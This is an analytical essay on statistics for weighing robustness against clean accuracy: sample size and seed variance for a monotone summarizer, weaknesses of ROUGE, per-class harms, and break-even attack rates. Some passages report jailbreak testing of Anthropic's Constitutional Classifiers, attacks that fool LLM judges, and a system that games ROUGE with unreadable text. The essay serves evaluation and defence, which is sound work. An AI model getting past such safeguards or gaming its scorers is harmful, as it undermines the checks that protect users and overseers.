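### How many articles would be enough?

The number of examples needed for 80% power is about

n = (2.80 × s / (M − loss))²,

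where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and "loss" is the true loss. The number 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With a correlation of 0.7, s is about 8 points. If the true loss is 0.8, a margin of 1.5 requires (2.80 × 8 / 0.7)² ≈ 1,000 articles. A margin of 1 requires (2.80 × 8 / 0.2)² ≈ 12,500.

The second figure is so large because the true loss of 0.8 is close to the margin of 1. If there were no true loss, about 500 articles would be enough for the same margin. This table shows how the results depend on the correlation, again with a true loss of 0.8 for the last two columns.

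| Assumed correlation | 95% interval with 200 articles | Articles needed, margin 1.5 | Articles needed, margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.8 to +1.2 | 3,400 | 41,500 |
| 0.5 | −2.2 to +0.6 | 1,700 | 20,800 |
| 0.7 | −1.9 to +0.3 | 1,000 | 12,500 |
| 0.9 | −1.4 to −0.2 | 340 | 4,200 |

If the correlation were 0.9, the published result would meet a margin of 1.5, but it would also show that the monotone model is worse than the baseline. With only 200 articles, meeting a margin of 1 would require a correlation above 0.99.

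The full CNN/DailyMail test set has 11,490 articles, slightly fewer than the 12,500 needed with a correlation of 0.7. Using all of them would give about 77% power. If the measured loss were still 0.8, the paired interval would be about −0.95 to −0.65, which is within a margin of 1 and excludes zero, confirming a real loss. An unpaired analysis of the same summaries would give −1.07 to −0.53, which extends past the margin. Generating 11,490 summaries with a 60-million-parameter model takes little computing time, so the small sample was avoidable.

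With 200 articles, a correlation of 0.7 and a true loss of 0.8 points, the monotone model had about a 24% chance of meeting a margin of 1.5 and a 5% chance of meeting a margin of 1. A small test that succeeds also gives a misleading estimate, because the measured loss would have to be below 0.4 points, half the true loss, to meet a margin of 1.5. Card and colleagues describe a corresponding problem in tests that look for a difference. When these tests have low power, their significant results tend to exaggerate the effect. In this example, the measured loss would have to be at least 1.1 points to be significant.

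The formula assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve. When that is doubtful, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. This means generating thousands of artificial datasets with an assumed loss and a realistic spread, applying the planned test to each, and counting how often it detects the loss.

### Variation between training runs

The intervals so far account only for the choice of articles, so they describe only two particular trained models. A claim about monotonicity itself must also account for the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the data sample, the initial weights and the choice of training settings all markedly affect benchmark results.

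If each model is the average of k training runs, the variance of the difference (its standard error squared) is roughly

s²/n + 2σ²/k,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same method. A larger test set reduces only the first term. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, make this point and measure σ in collections of networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The last column gives the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point, if the two methods really are equal.

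| Task | Runs in the collection | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1,000 | 48.7 | 1.36 | 33 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 25 | 62.8 | 6.09 | 636 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 25 | 92.0 | 0.49 | 5 |
| MNLI (a larger relative of RTE) | 25 | 84.3 | 0.21 | 5 |

For MNLI the formula gives 3 runs, but Knopov and Shvai advise using at least 5. The three language tasks use the same 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, yet the spread differs by a factor of almost 30, so one can't take σ from another task. Each copy of BERT was pretrained separately, so these figures may also overstate the spread for models that start from one pretrained checkpoint, as both of Cooper and colleagues' models did.

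Knopov and Shvai began with an earlier experiment by Knopov that had only two runs per method. The methods' average AUC differed by 0.0056. To show equivalence, the 90% interval for the difference had to fit between −0.01 and +0.01, but it ran from −0.032 to +0.043, almost four times as wide. Given the spread between the runs, the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Twelve runs per method would have given it an 80% chance if the methods were equal.

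Nobody has published σ, the standard deviation across training runs, for the monotone summarizer. Cooper and colleagues describe five training seeds in their appendix and promise averages and standard deviations across them, but their results tables cover only seed 42. Suppose σ is 0.5 ROUGE-L points. With one run per model, even the full test set would give an interval of about −2.2 to +0.6, which is wider than the paired interval from 200 articles because that interval ignores variation from retraining. If the true average loss is 0.8, showing that it is within a margin of 1.5 would take about ten runs of each model. For a margin of 1, it would take about 100, even with unlimited articles.

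Ten runs of a model this small are practical, but that number depends on a guess about σ. Knopov and Shvai suggest estimating σ from a pilot of four to six runs per method, then doing a separate set of runs for the test. Small pilots often underestimate σ. In their simulations with the 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks, pilots of five runs per method made the experiment too small about two-thirds of the time. Using a cautious upper estimate of σ largely corrected this but required more runs.

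Random choices can change which method looks better. Singh compared two ways of compressing language models, both of which use a random sample of text to adjust the compressed weights. Drawing a different sample reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons.

### Repeating an attack is not retraining

Attack results vary for the same reasons, and an attack that makes random choices adds another source of variation. Cooper and colleagues repeated their HotFlip attack with two more random seeds on the same trained models. The results were identical, and they take this as confirmation that the robustness improvement is stable. But the attack they describe has no obvious random step, so it should give the same result every time on the same model and articles. The repetitions therefore did not test how a retrained model would perform, or how the results would change with other articles.

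*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, acknowledges a similar limit. Its three repeated runs differed only because of small irregularities in how the servers computed the answers, so they weren't independent samples. The paper suggests that a paired test on its 5,000 individual problems would have given stronger evidence.

The robustness gain, however, is far too large to come from the choice of articles. The attack success rate fell by 44 points on 100 articles, and even without pairing, the 95% interval for that drop runs from about 32 to 56 points. Retraining would have to change the success rate by tens of points to remove the gap. That seems unlikely, though no published result rules it out. To check, researchers could train several copies of each model, attack every copy on the same articles, and calculate the interval from the variation between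 copies.

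## What can an average score fail to show?

Testing more articles and training more copies of each model would give a more precise estimate of the monotone model's 0.8-point loss in ROUGE-L, but even an exact figure could be misleading. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, which is only a rough guide to a summary's quality, and the average can barely change while a few summaries become much worse.

### Would readers notice a loss of one point?

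*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) measured how often ROUGE ranks two summarizers in the same order as people do. It used two sets of human ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries, covering 16 and 25 summarizers, and compared the summarizers in pairs. Leaving aside ties, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that ROUGE and people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau is 1 if the orders always match, and ranking each pair by coin toss would give a tau of about 0.

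Over all pairs of summarizers, the rank correlation (tau) between ROUGE-1 and human judgments was 0.45 in one set and 0.73 in the other. For pairs whose scores were at most 0.5 points apart, tau was 0.08 and 0.0, so the summarizer with the higher score was the one people preferred only about 54% and 50% of the time. Published improvements are typically this small, averaging 0.49 points on CNN/DailyMail in 23 papers from 2020 and 2021.

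These estimates come from few pairs (about 24 in the smaller set), and the human ratings are noisy. If two summarizers are equally good, no score can predict which one a particular group of raters will prefer. So the result shows that a tiny ROUGE gap carries almost no information, but not that such gaps hide large differences in quality. Gaps of 5 to 10 points do match human preferences.

The monotone model scores 1.3 ROUGE-1 points below its baseline, a gap larger than 0.5 but far smaller than 5. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the baseline's summaries, and it shows little about how strong that preference would be.

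The smaller set of ratings comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Three experts rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 5 for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims), fluency (the quality of single sentences) and relevance (the choice of content). This table gives tau between the experts' ratings and some automatic measures.

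| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| SummaQA | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Summary length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The monotone model's loss looks smallest on ROUGE-L, but ROUGE-L agrees with the experts less than ROUGE-1 does on every quality. Summary length alone predicts consistency better than ROUGE-L does. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 16 models. For ROUGE-2, Deutsch and colleagues cite a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.84.

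The reference summaries are part of the problem. The experts gave them 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while a program that copies the first three sentences of each article got 4.16 and 4.14. Many references are bullet points run together, and some include links to other stories, so a model can lose ROUGE points by leaving out material that no reader wants.

### Other automatic measures

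BERTScore compares words by the vectors that BERT assigns to them, so a synonym can earn partial credit. Deutsch and colleagues compared its rankings of summarizers with the human ratings in SummEval and found a Kendall's tau of 0.77 over all pairs of summarizers, but only 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. Like ROUGE, BERTScore is less reliable when summarizers are similar, though it retains more of its correlation with human ratings than ROUGE does.

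Other measures check facts. SummaQA blanks out names in the article and tests whether a question-answering program can fill them in from the summary. Its tau with consistency is 0.60, hardly better than ROUGE-2's. It can also miss errors, because a summary can contain every name and still reverse the claim about them.

A language model can also act as the judge. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) gives the model an article and a summary and asks for a rating from 1 to 5 on each of SummEval's four qualities. Such a judge can in principle detect a reversed claim. But language models may favour the longer text, the one they read first, or one that resembles their own writing, so a careful test shows each pair in both orders and checks the verdicts against human ones. Maloyan's results showed that judges are also vulnerable to attack. In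 a robustness test, the judge should read the original article instead of the altered one, because the attack may otherwise mislead both the summarizer and the judge.

### Unreadable text with a high score

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a system that gets high ROUGE scores without writing summaries. A network predicts which words of the article will occur in the reference summary, and a simple rule then strings together the longest runs of those words. The output contains fragments such as "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The."

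On CNN/DailyMail, this broken text scored 48.18 in ROUGE-1 and 45.35 in ROUGE-L, while the best of six real summarizers scored 46.67 and 43.54. It did worse on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, with 19.84 against 22.15. On BERTScore, even a single full stop scored higher than every real summarizer, averaging about 89.2.

Nobody trained the monotone model to exploit ROUGE, so there is no reason to suspect that it writes text like this. But the experiment shows that two systems can have similar ROUGE-L scores when only one of them produces readable summaries, so somebody has to read the output to check that it is readable.

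### A missing "not"

Suppose the reference summary is "The regulator said on Tuesday that the new asthma drug is not safe for children under the age of twelve." One model reproduces this sentence but leaves out "not". Another writes "On Tuesday the regulator said that the new asthma drug is unsafe for children under twelve."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without "not" (false) | 97.4 | 91.9 | 97.4 |
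| Rewording (true) | 83.3 | 58.8 | 72.2 |

The false summary scores higher on all three measures. A model that always copied the reference but dropped a "not" in one summary out of ten would lose only about 0.26 ROUGE-L points on average. In realistic summaries, dropping a "not" can raise the score. If a 60-word summary shares a sequence of 14 words with a 50-word reference, its ROUGE-L is 25.5. Deleting a "not" outside that sequence shortens the summary and raises the score to 25.7.

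Monotonicity might affect errors of this kind. Cooper and colleagues argue that ordinary feed-forward sublayers can reverse a meaning by letting features cancel, which they regard as a cause of brittle behaviour. Suppose attention has carried "not" to the position of "safe" and so raised a coordinate that represents negation. An ordinary sublayer could respond by lowering the coordinate for safety, but a monotone sublayer can't, so either attention must lower that coordinate or a separate coordinate for danger must rise.

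If fine-tuning didn't fully teach the model to do this, it may lose negations more often than the baseline. The opposite is also possible, because a model with less cancellation may reverse fewer meanings by accident. Both are hypotheses, and Cooper and colleagues report no human ratings, factual checks or tests of negation. Researchers could choose articles whose main claim contains a negation and count how often each model reverses that claim. They could also insert or delete a "not" in the article and check whether the summary changes to match.

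### When a few cases bear the loss

An average loss of 0.8 points over 200 articles could mean that every summary is 0.8 points worse, or that 20 summaries are 8 points worse and the other 180 are unchanged.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested whether pruning an image classifier changed its accuracy on each ImageNet class relative to its overall accuracy. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.68% to 75.87%, but 170 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to overall accuracy. At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy was 72.60% and 637 classes changed significantly. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

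The test used a 5% threshold, so about 50 classes would cross it by chance even if pruning affected all classes equally. The 68 classes that shifted at 30% sparsity are therefore weak evidence of an unequal effect, while 170 and 637 are far too many to be chance. Two compressed networks can also have the same average accuracy but differ in how the loss is spread across classes. Pruning 30% of the weights and one form of quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, both gave 76.46% accuracy, but 68 classes shifted with pruning and 119 with quantization.

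Hooker and colleagues then identified the images where the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% sparsity, these were about 10% of the ImageNet test set. They were already hard for an unpruned network, which got only 39.8% of a sample of them right, compared with 76.8% of all test images. In a study with 85 people, 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. A user may care about errors on fine distinctions, though hardly about errors on mislabelled images.

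Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with text classifiers in *As easy as PIE*. With the pruning method that did the least damage overall, removing half of BERT's weights changed its usual answer on 10% of film reviews and 5% of sentence pairs. They report that accuracy falls much more on these texts than on average, but this is almost guaranteed because the texts were selected for disagreement between the pruned and unpruned models. The useful finding is that the affected texts tended to be longer and more complex.

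Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression hurts accuracy on infrequent kinds of example. But Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three language models under 11 compression methods and found that well-known facts lost a larger fraction of their original accuracy than obscure ones. They also found that the overall score for social bias can stay stable while bias shifts in opposite directions for different groups. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reviews evidence that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that disparities appear at high sparsity. Nobody can safely predict which group will do worse, so each constrained model needs its own breakdown of results by group.

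### Cats and cars

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small CIFAR-10 network with and without attacks of size 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences between classes.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training (%) | Clean error, adversarial training (%) | Error under attack, adversarial training (%) |
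|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

The robust network's clean accuracy is 23.5 points lower for cats and 4.3 points lower for cars. Cats also gain the least protection, since the network still misclassifies more than four-fifths of them under attack. But errors on cars grew by a factor of 3.4, slightly more than the factor of 3.1 for cats. The accuracy gap between cats and cars might therefore have widened simply because the network got worse at everything.

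Xu and colleagues address this with a simple model in which one class is more spread out than the other. Suppose a single input value is centred on −2 for the compact class and 2 for the spread-out class, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best cut-off for clean accuracy is about −0.34, which gives errors of 4.9% on the compact class and 12.1% on the spread-out one. If an attacker can move the value by 1, the best cut-off under attack is about 0.24. Clean error then falls to 1.3% on the compact class and rises to 18.9% on the spread-out one. Average clean error rises by only 1.6 points, but error on the harder, spread-out class rises by 6.8 points. Robust training can therefore favour the easier class, in addition to any general decline in accuracy.

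Later studies also found gaps between classes, but their results differ on whether helping the weakest classes lowers average performance. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found these gaps across many datasets and architectures, and giving weak classes more weight in training lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) describes a method that adapts the training settings to each class and improves the worst class while maintaining average performance. The paper also cites evidence that training against larger input changes widens the gaps.

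*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 22 robust models. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, which suggests that the pictures are partly responsible. More robust models tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. Some of this may be due to scale, because doubling every class's score would also double the gap.

### What to report beside the average

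An average score can fail to show how results differ between groups. For classifiers, the natural groups are the classes. For malware detectors, researchers can report the rates of missed malware and false alarms separately. For summarizers, the groups could be articles of different lengths or topics, or articles with and without a negation in the main claim. Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the results, because the worst of many small groups will look bad by chance. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so a single network's accuracy on one class has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

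The worst tenth of cases needs similar caution. If the 200 differences between the monotone model and its baseline follow a bell curve with the spread of 8 points assumed earlier, the lowest 20 would average about −14 even if the models were equally good. They should be compared with the worst tenth of differences between two baselines from separate training runs. If that tenth averages −14 and the monotone model's averages −20, the constraint is seriously hurting results on some articles.

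Severe errors deserve a separate count, using a definition fixed in advance. The definition could include reversed claims, wrong names or numbers, and statements that the article doesn't support. Chen and colleagues give the example of an article in which Barack Obama asks voters to support his government's economic policies. After they replaced "government" with "party", the summarizer wrote that Obama was urging voters to back the policies of the GOP, the rival party. An error like this can completely mislead a reader even though most of the words still match. If a check of 200 summaries finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

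Finally, people should compare the two models' summaries directly. Each rater would see an article and both summaries in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one or call a tie. Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting judgements on pairs of similar systems instead of rating many different systems separately. The choice of raters matters because in SummEval, ratings from paid online workers had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings, and the experts agreed well only after a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

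If readers preferred the baseline in 55% of cases, a study would need about 780 comparisons to detect this with 80% power. A second set of comparisons, using articles that an attacker has altered, would show whether the monotone model gives people better summaries of those articles.

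## How large a loss is acceptable?

A loss of clean performance is acceptable if the harm that a constraint prevents under attack outweighs the harm it causes on ordinary inputs. This depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, so an 11-point loss may suit one use and be far too large for another. One can decide in four steps:

1. Test the candidate models on clean and attacked inputs, with the same score for both.
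2. Reject any model that is worse than another on clean inputs and no better under attack.
3. For each remaining constrained model, calculate the break-even attack rate, the share of attacked inputs above which it does better overall than the baseline.
4. Compare this rate with the attack rates that seem plausible. If they lie on both sides of it, use a rule that doesn't require a single estimate.

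### Models to reject at any attack rate

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. For example, Chiron and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 dominates their network with a bound of 1, so choosing between them doesn't require estimating the attack rate.

The check also works with more than two measures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers tried to get past each system. In this table, a vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Lower is better in every column.

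| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Queries refused in production (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| The same, with a first stage that reads the model's internal activity | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

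The third system has better figures than the first two on all three measures, so there is no reason to use either. The choice between the third and fourth is harder because the fourth needs about an eighth of the computation but refuses 14 more queries in every 100,000. The fourth's lower vulnerability rate is weak evidence of better security, because testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the third. If the two were equally secure, chance alone would make the fourth look at least this good about half the time.

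### The break-even attack rate

Let c be the clean cost and g the constrained model's gain in accuracy on attacked inputs, both in percentage points. An attacker alters a share p of the inputs, and an error on an altered input does k times as much harm as an ordinary error. The constraint adds errors in proportion to (1 − p) × c and prevents errors in proportion to p × g. It therefore pays when

k × p × g > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > c/(k × g).

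The two sides are equal at the break-even rate, which is

c / (c + k × g).

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues derived this rule for k = 1 in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021). They applied it to two CIFAR-10 networks, an ordinary one with 95.2% clean accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 87.3%, and found a break-even rate of about 17%. Below that rate, the ordinary network classifies more inputs correctly.

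We can do the same for LipNeXt at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues compare it with other certified networks, so for the ordinary model's accuracy in the table we use 96.0%, the published figure for a WideResNet-28-10 that Bunzel cites. We also assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds.

| LipNeXt model | c | g | Break-even rate, k = 1 | Break-even rate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
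| 256 million parameters, no generated pictures | 11.0 | 73.2 | 13% | 0.75% |
| 512 million parameters, with generated pictures | 3.3 | 81.7 | 4% | 0.2% |

Suppose a user has 10,000 pictures and an attacker alters 5% of them. The smaller LipNeXt makes 1,045 more errors than the ordinary model on the 9,500 clean pictures and 366 fewer on the 500 attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, LipNeXt is the worse choice. But if an error on an attacked picture is 20 times as harmful as one on a clean picture, preventing 366 of them does as much good as preventing 7,320 errors on clean pictures, so LipNeXt is a much better choice.

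The ordinary model might classify some attacked inputs correctly. The unconstrained network of Chiron and colleagues kept only 0.28% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but an ordinary model could do much better at 36/255, which is less than a third of that radius. This table shows how that would change the break-even rates.

| Ordinary model's accuracy under attack (assumed) | Smaller LipNeXt, k = 1 | Smaller LipNeXt, k = 20 | Larger LipNeXt, k = 1 | Larger LipNeXt, k = 20 |
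|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 0.75% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.0% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 25% | 1.6% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 45% | 4.0% | 13% | 0.8% |

The assumption matters a lot, and attacking an ordinary model at this radius would provide a measurement to use instead. Using certified accuracy causes an error in the other direction, because it is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If the smaller LipNeXt kept its full 85.0% under attack and the ordinary model kept nothing, the break-even rate for k = 1 would be 11.5% instead of 13%. The break-even rate also depends on the baseline. The larger LipNeXt's rate rises from 3.9% to 7.7% when the baseline is the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which has 99.5% accuracy.

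Samsinger and colleagues also include the cost of running each model. If the extra computation for 100 pictures costs as much as r errors, the break-even rate for k = 1 becomes (c + r)/(c + g). Setting r = 1 raises the smaller LipNeXt's break-even rate from 13.1% to 14.3%.

### Choosing among several models

When there are several networks to choose from, the best choice changes as attacks become more common. Chiron and colleagues attacked their unconstrained network as well as the constrained ones, so there is no need to assume a figure for its accuracy under attack. This table shows which of their networks classifies the most inputs correctly at each attack rate.

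| Attack rate | Best network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | Unconstrained | 92.95 | 0.28 |
| 12–17% | L = 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 |
| 17–23% | L = 32 | 86.73 | 41.93 |
| 23–56% | L = 16 | 85.49 | 46.14 |
| Above 56% | L = 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 |

If an error on an attacked input is k times as harmful as an error on an ordinary input, the table can be used with kp/(1 − p + kp) in place of the attack rate p. With p = 5% and k = 20, this gives 51%, so the best choice is L = 16.

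Some models are never the best choice, even though no single alternative beats them at every attack rate. Suppose three models have clean accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85%, and accuracies under attack of 0%, 20% and 50%. The middle model beats the first only at attack rates above 20% and the third only below about 14%, so at least one of the others is always better. Samsinger and colleagues found such cases among networks trained with "free" adversarial training, a fast method that reuses each batch of pictures m times in a row. The ordinary network was best below an attack rate of about 10%, m = 2 was best from there to about 30%, and m = 8 was best above that. The networks with m = 4 and m = 10 were never best.

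### A common unit for the monotone model

The formula doesn't apply to the figures Cooper and colleagues published for their monotone summarizer, because the 0.8-point loss on clean inputs is measured in ROUGE-L and the 44-point robustness gain is measured in attack success rate. Entering both would give a meaningless break-even rate of 1.8%.

The formula uses each model's ROUGE-L under attack. If those scores were 22.5 for the baseline and 23.5 for the monotone model, as in the earlier hypothetical, the gain would be 1 point, and the break-even rate would be 44% for k = 1 or 3.8% for k = 20. If the true drop in clean ROUGE-L were 1.9 points, near the top of the interval estimated earlier, and the gain stayed the same, the rate for k = 1 would rise to 66%. The monotone model might also have no gain. Rough estimates of its loss under attack suggest that it does worse than the baseline under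 attack as well, and if its ROUGE-L under attack were also lower, it would fail the dominance check.

The two effects would be easier to weigh if readers judged which summaries were unacceptable. For example, if the constraint caused one more unacceptable summary per 100 clean inputs and prevented 20 per 100 attacked inputs, it would break even when 4.8% of all inputs were attacked.

### Attackers respond to the defence

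The formula treats the attack rate as fixed, but attackers can change their behaviour when they meet a new defence. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, each attack costs a to carry out, a success earns s, and a failure costs a further f, for example through a risk of punishment. Attacking pays if the share of attacks that succeed is above

(a + f)/(s + f).

With a = 1, s = 50 and f = 0, an attack pays if it succeeds more than 2% of the time. The smaller LipNeXt may get up to 26.8% of attacked pictures wrong, so attackers would have no reason to stop. With f = 20, the threshold rises to 30%, so attacking the ordinary model would still pay but attacking LipNeXt would not.

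A low attack rate may therefore be a result of the defence, and removing the defence could bring attacks back. The formula should use the attack rate the organization would face with the ordinary model. If the defence deters attackers completely, the case for it is slightly stronger than the formula implies. For the larger LipNeXt, complete deterrence would lower the break-even rate from 3.9% to 3.4%.

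Samsinger and colleagues expect a and f to be small compared with s in practice, so attackers would alter every input they can. The attack rate would then equal the share of inputs they can alter, which may be as low as 1%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds that, in theory, a defender facing a strategic attacker may do best by switching at random between classifiers. Samsinger and colleagues find a similar solution in their model but doubt its practical value, because a small change by either side gives the other a reason to abandon it.

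Attackers can also make changes that the defence doesn't cover. If half of the attackers used changes large enough to fool both models, the larger LipNeXt's gain would halve and its break-even rate would rise from 3.9% to 7.5%.

### Uncertain and unequal harms

It is often hard to say how much worse an attacked error is than an ordinary one. Solving the formula for k makes the judgement easier. The constraint pays if k is above

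c × (1 − p) / (g × p).

If an attacker alters one input in 1,000, the accuracy loss is acceptable only if k is at least 150 for the smaller LipNeXt and 40 for the larger one. An organization may not know k exactly but still be confident that it is above 40, for example if an attack could let a thief into a bank account, or below 40, if an attack would only cause a holiday photograph to be mislabeled.

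The formula also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. The loss of clean accuracy affects ordinary users, while the benefit may go to people who never use the model. If most of the extra errors fall on one group, the total can favour the constraint even though that group only loses from it. Calculating c separately for each group would show this.

### Rules that don't need an attack rate

One alternative is to set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy and choose the most robust model below it. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar when they adjusted classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before testing the classifiers' robustness. This protects ordinary users and makes the comparison fairer. But a strict limit will reject a model that is slightly over it, however much robustness the model adds. The limit also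 has to be a number. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI expects its safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic", which is too vague to test.

A second rule is to set a minimum for robustness and choose the most accurate model that meets it. This makes sense when a successful attack would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate how likely one is. However, setting the minimum slightly higher than necessary can sacrifice a lot of accuracy. Among the networks of Chiron and colleagues, raising the minimum accuracy under attack from 46% to 47% changes the choice from L = 16 to L = 4, which lowers clean accuracy by 7.3 points.

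Minimax regret uses a range of attack rates instead of a single estimate. A model's regret at a given attack rate is how far its overall accuracy falls short of the best available model's at that rate. One chooses the model whose largest regret over the range is smallest. Each model's overall accuracy changes linearly with the attack rate, so its largest regret occurs at one end of the range. This table shows the regrets, in percentage points, if the attack rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30% and all errors are equally harmful.

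| Network | Regret at 0% | Regret at 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| L = 128 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| L = 32 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| L = 16 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| L = 4 | 14.8 | 3.4 | 14.8 |

Minimax regret selects L = 128. With an attack rate range of 0% to 5%, it would select the unconstrained network, and with a range of 0% to 100%, it would select L = 16. The rule therefore still requires a judgement about attack rates, though a less precise one. A fixed margin of 10 points would also select L = 16, and a minimum of 50% accuracy under attack would select L = 4. Because these rules can select different networks even with perfect measurements, an organization should choose its rule before it sees the results.

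### How drug trials set the margin

The FDA's guidance on noninferiority trials describes two steps for setting a margin. The trial's designers first estimate how much the existing drug helps, usually from earlier trials against a placebo. Suppose they estimate that it prevents 8 deaths per 100 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 10. They use the low end, 6, because a new drug that prevented 6 fewer deaths than the existing one might be no better than a placebo. They then use medical judgement to decide how much of this benefit patients could give up in return for the new drug's other advantages. If patients should keep at least half of the benefit, the margin is 3 deaths per 100.

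The first step also applies to summarization. Instead of using a trained summarizer, one can simply copy the first three sentences of each article. If the baseline scored only 2 ROUGE-L points more than this simple method, a loss of 0.8 points would erase 40% of its advantage. Researchers can measure that advantage by running the simple method on the same articles. In drug trials, giving seriously ill patients a placebo is often unethical, and when it is, the designers must assume that the old drug works as well as it did in earlier trials.

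Keeping half the benefit is a poor rule for classifiers. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary model reaches 96%, so the rule would allow a loss of 43 points. It is better to derive the margin from the expected gain in robustness, by solving the break-even formula for the clean cost:

largest acceptable clean cost = k × g × p/(1 − p).

With a gain of 73.2 points and an attack rate of 1%, the margin is 0.7 points for k = 1 and 14.8 points for k = 20. The smaller LipNeXt loses 11.0 points, so it is acceptable only in the second case. An organization can calculate this margin from a preliminary experiment and then use it in the noninferiority test on new data.

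Drug regulators also worry about biocreep, in which each new drug in a series is slightly worse than the one before. If a developer adds five constraints to a model in turn and each lowers accuracy by up to 1 point compared with the previous version, the total loss can reach 5 points without any step failing the test. Comparing every version with the original unconstrained model prevents this.

### Clean costs that developers have accepted

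Some developers of commercial language models have published how their safeguards affect ordinary use. These safeguards are separate classifiers, not constraints on the network itself, but deciding how large a loss to accept is similar. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's early system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the extra refusals and computation made the system less practical to deploy. Their newest system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, in a trial on live traffic in December 2025. Some of those queries may have been attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless queries refused could be lower.

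Suppose that one query in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and that the system stops 90% of these attempts. By the break-even formula, a refusal rate of 0.05% is worthwhile if stopping one attempt justifies about 560 needless refusals. At a rate of 0.38%, stopping one attempt would have to justify about 4,200. Many people would accept either figure to prevent help with weapons that can kill thousands, but not to block rude jokes.

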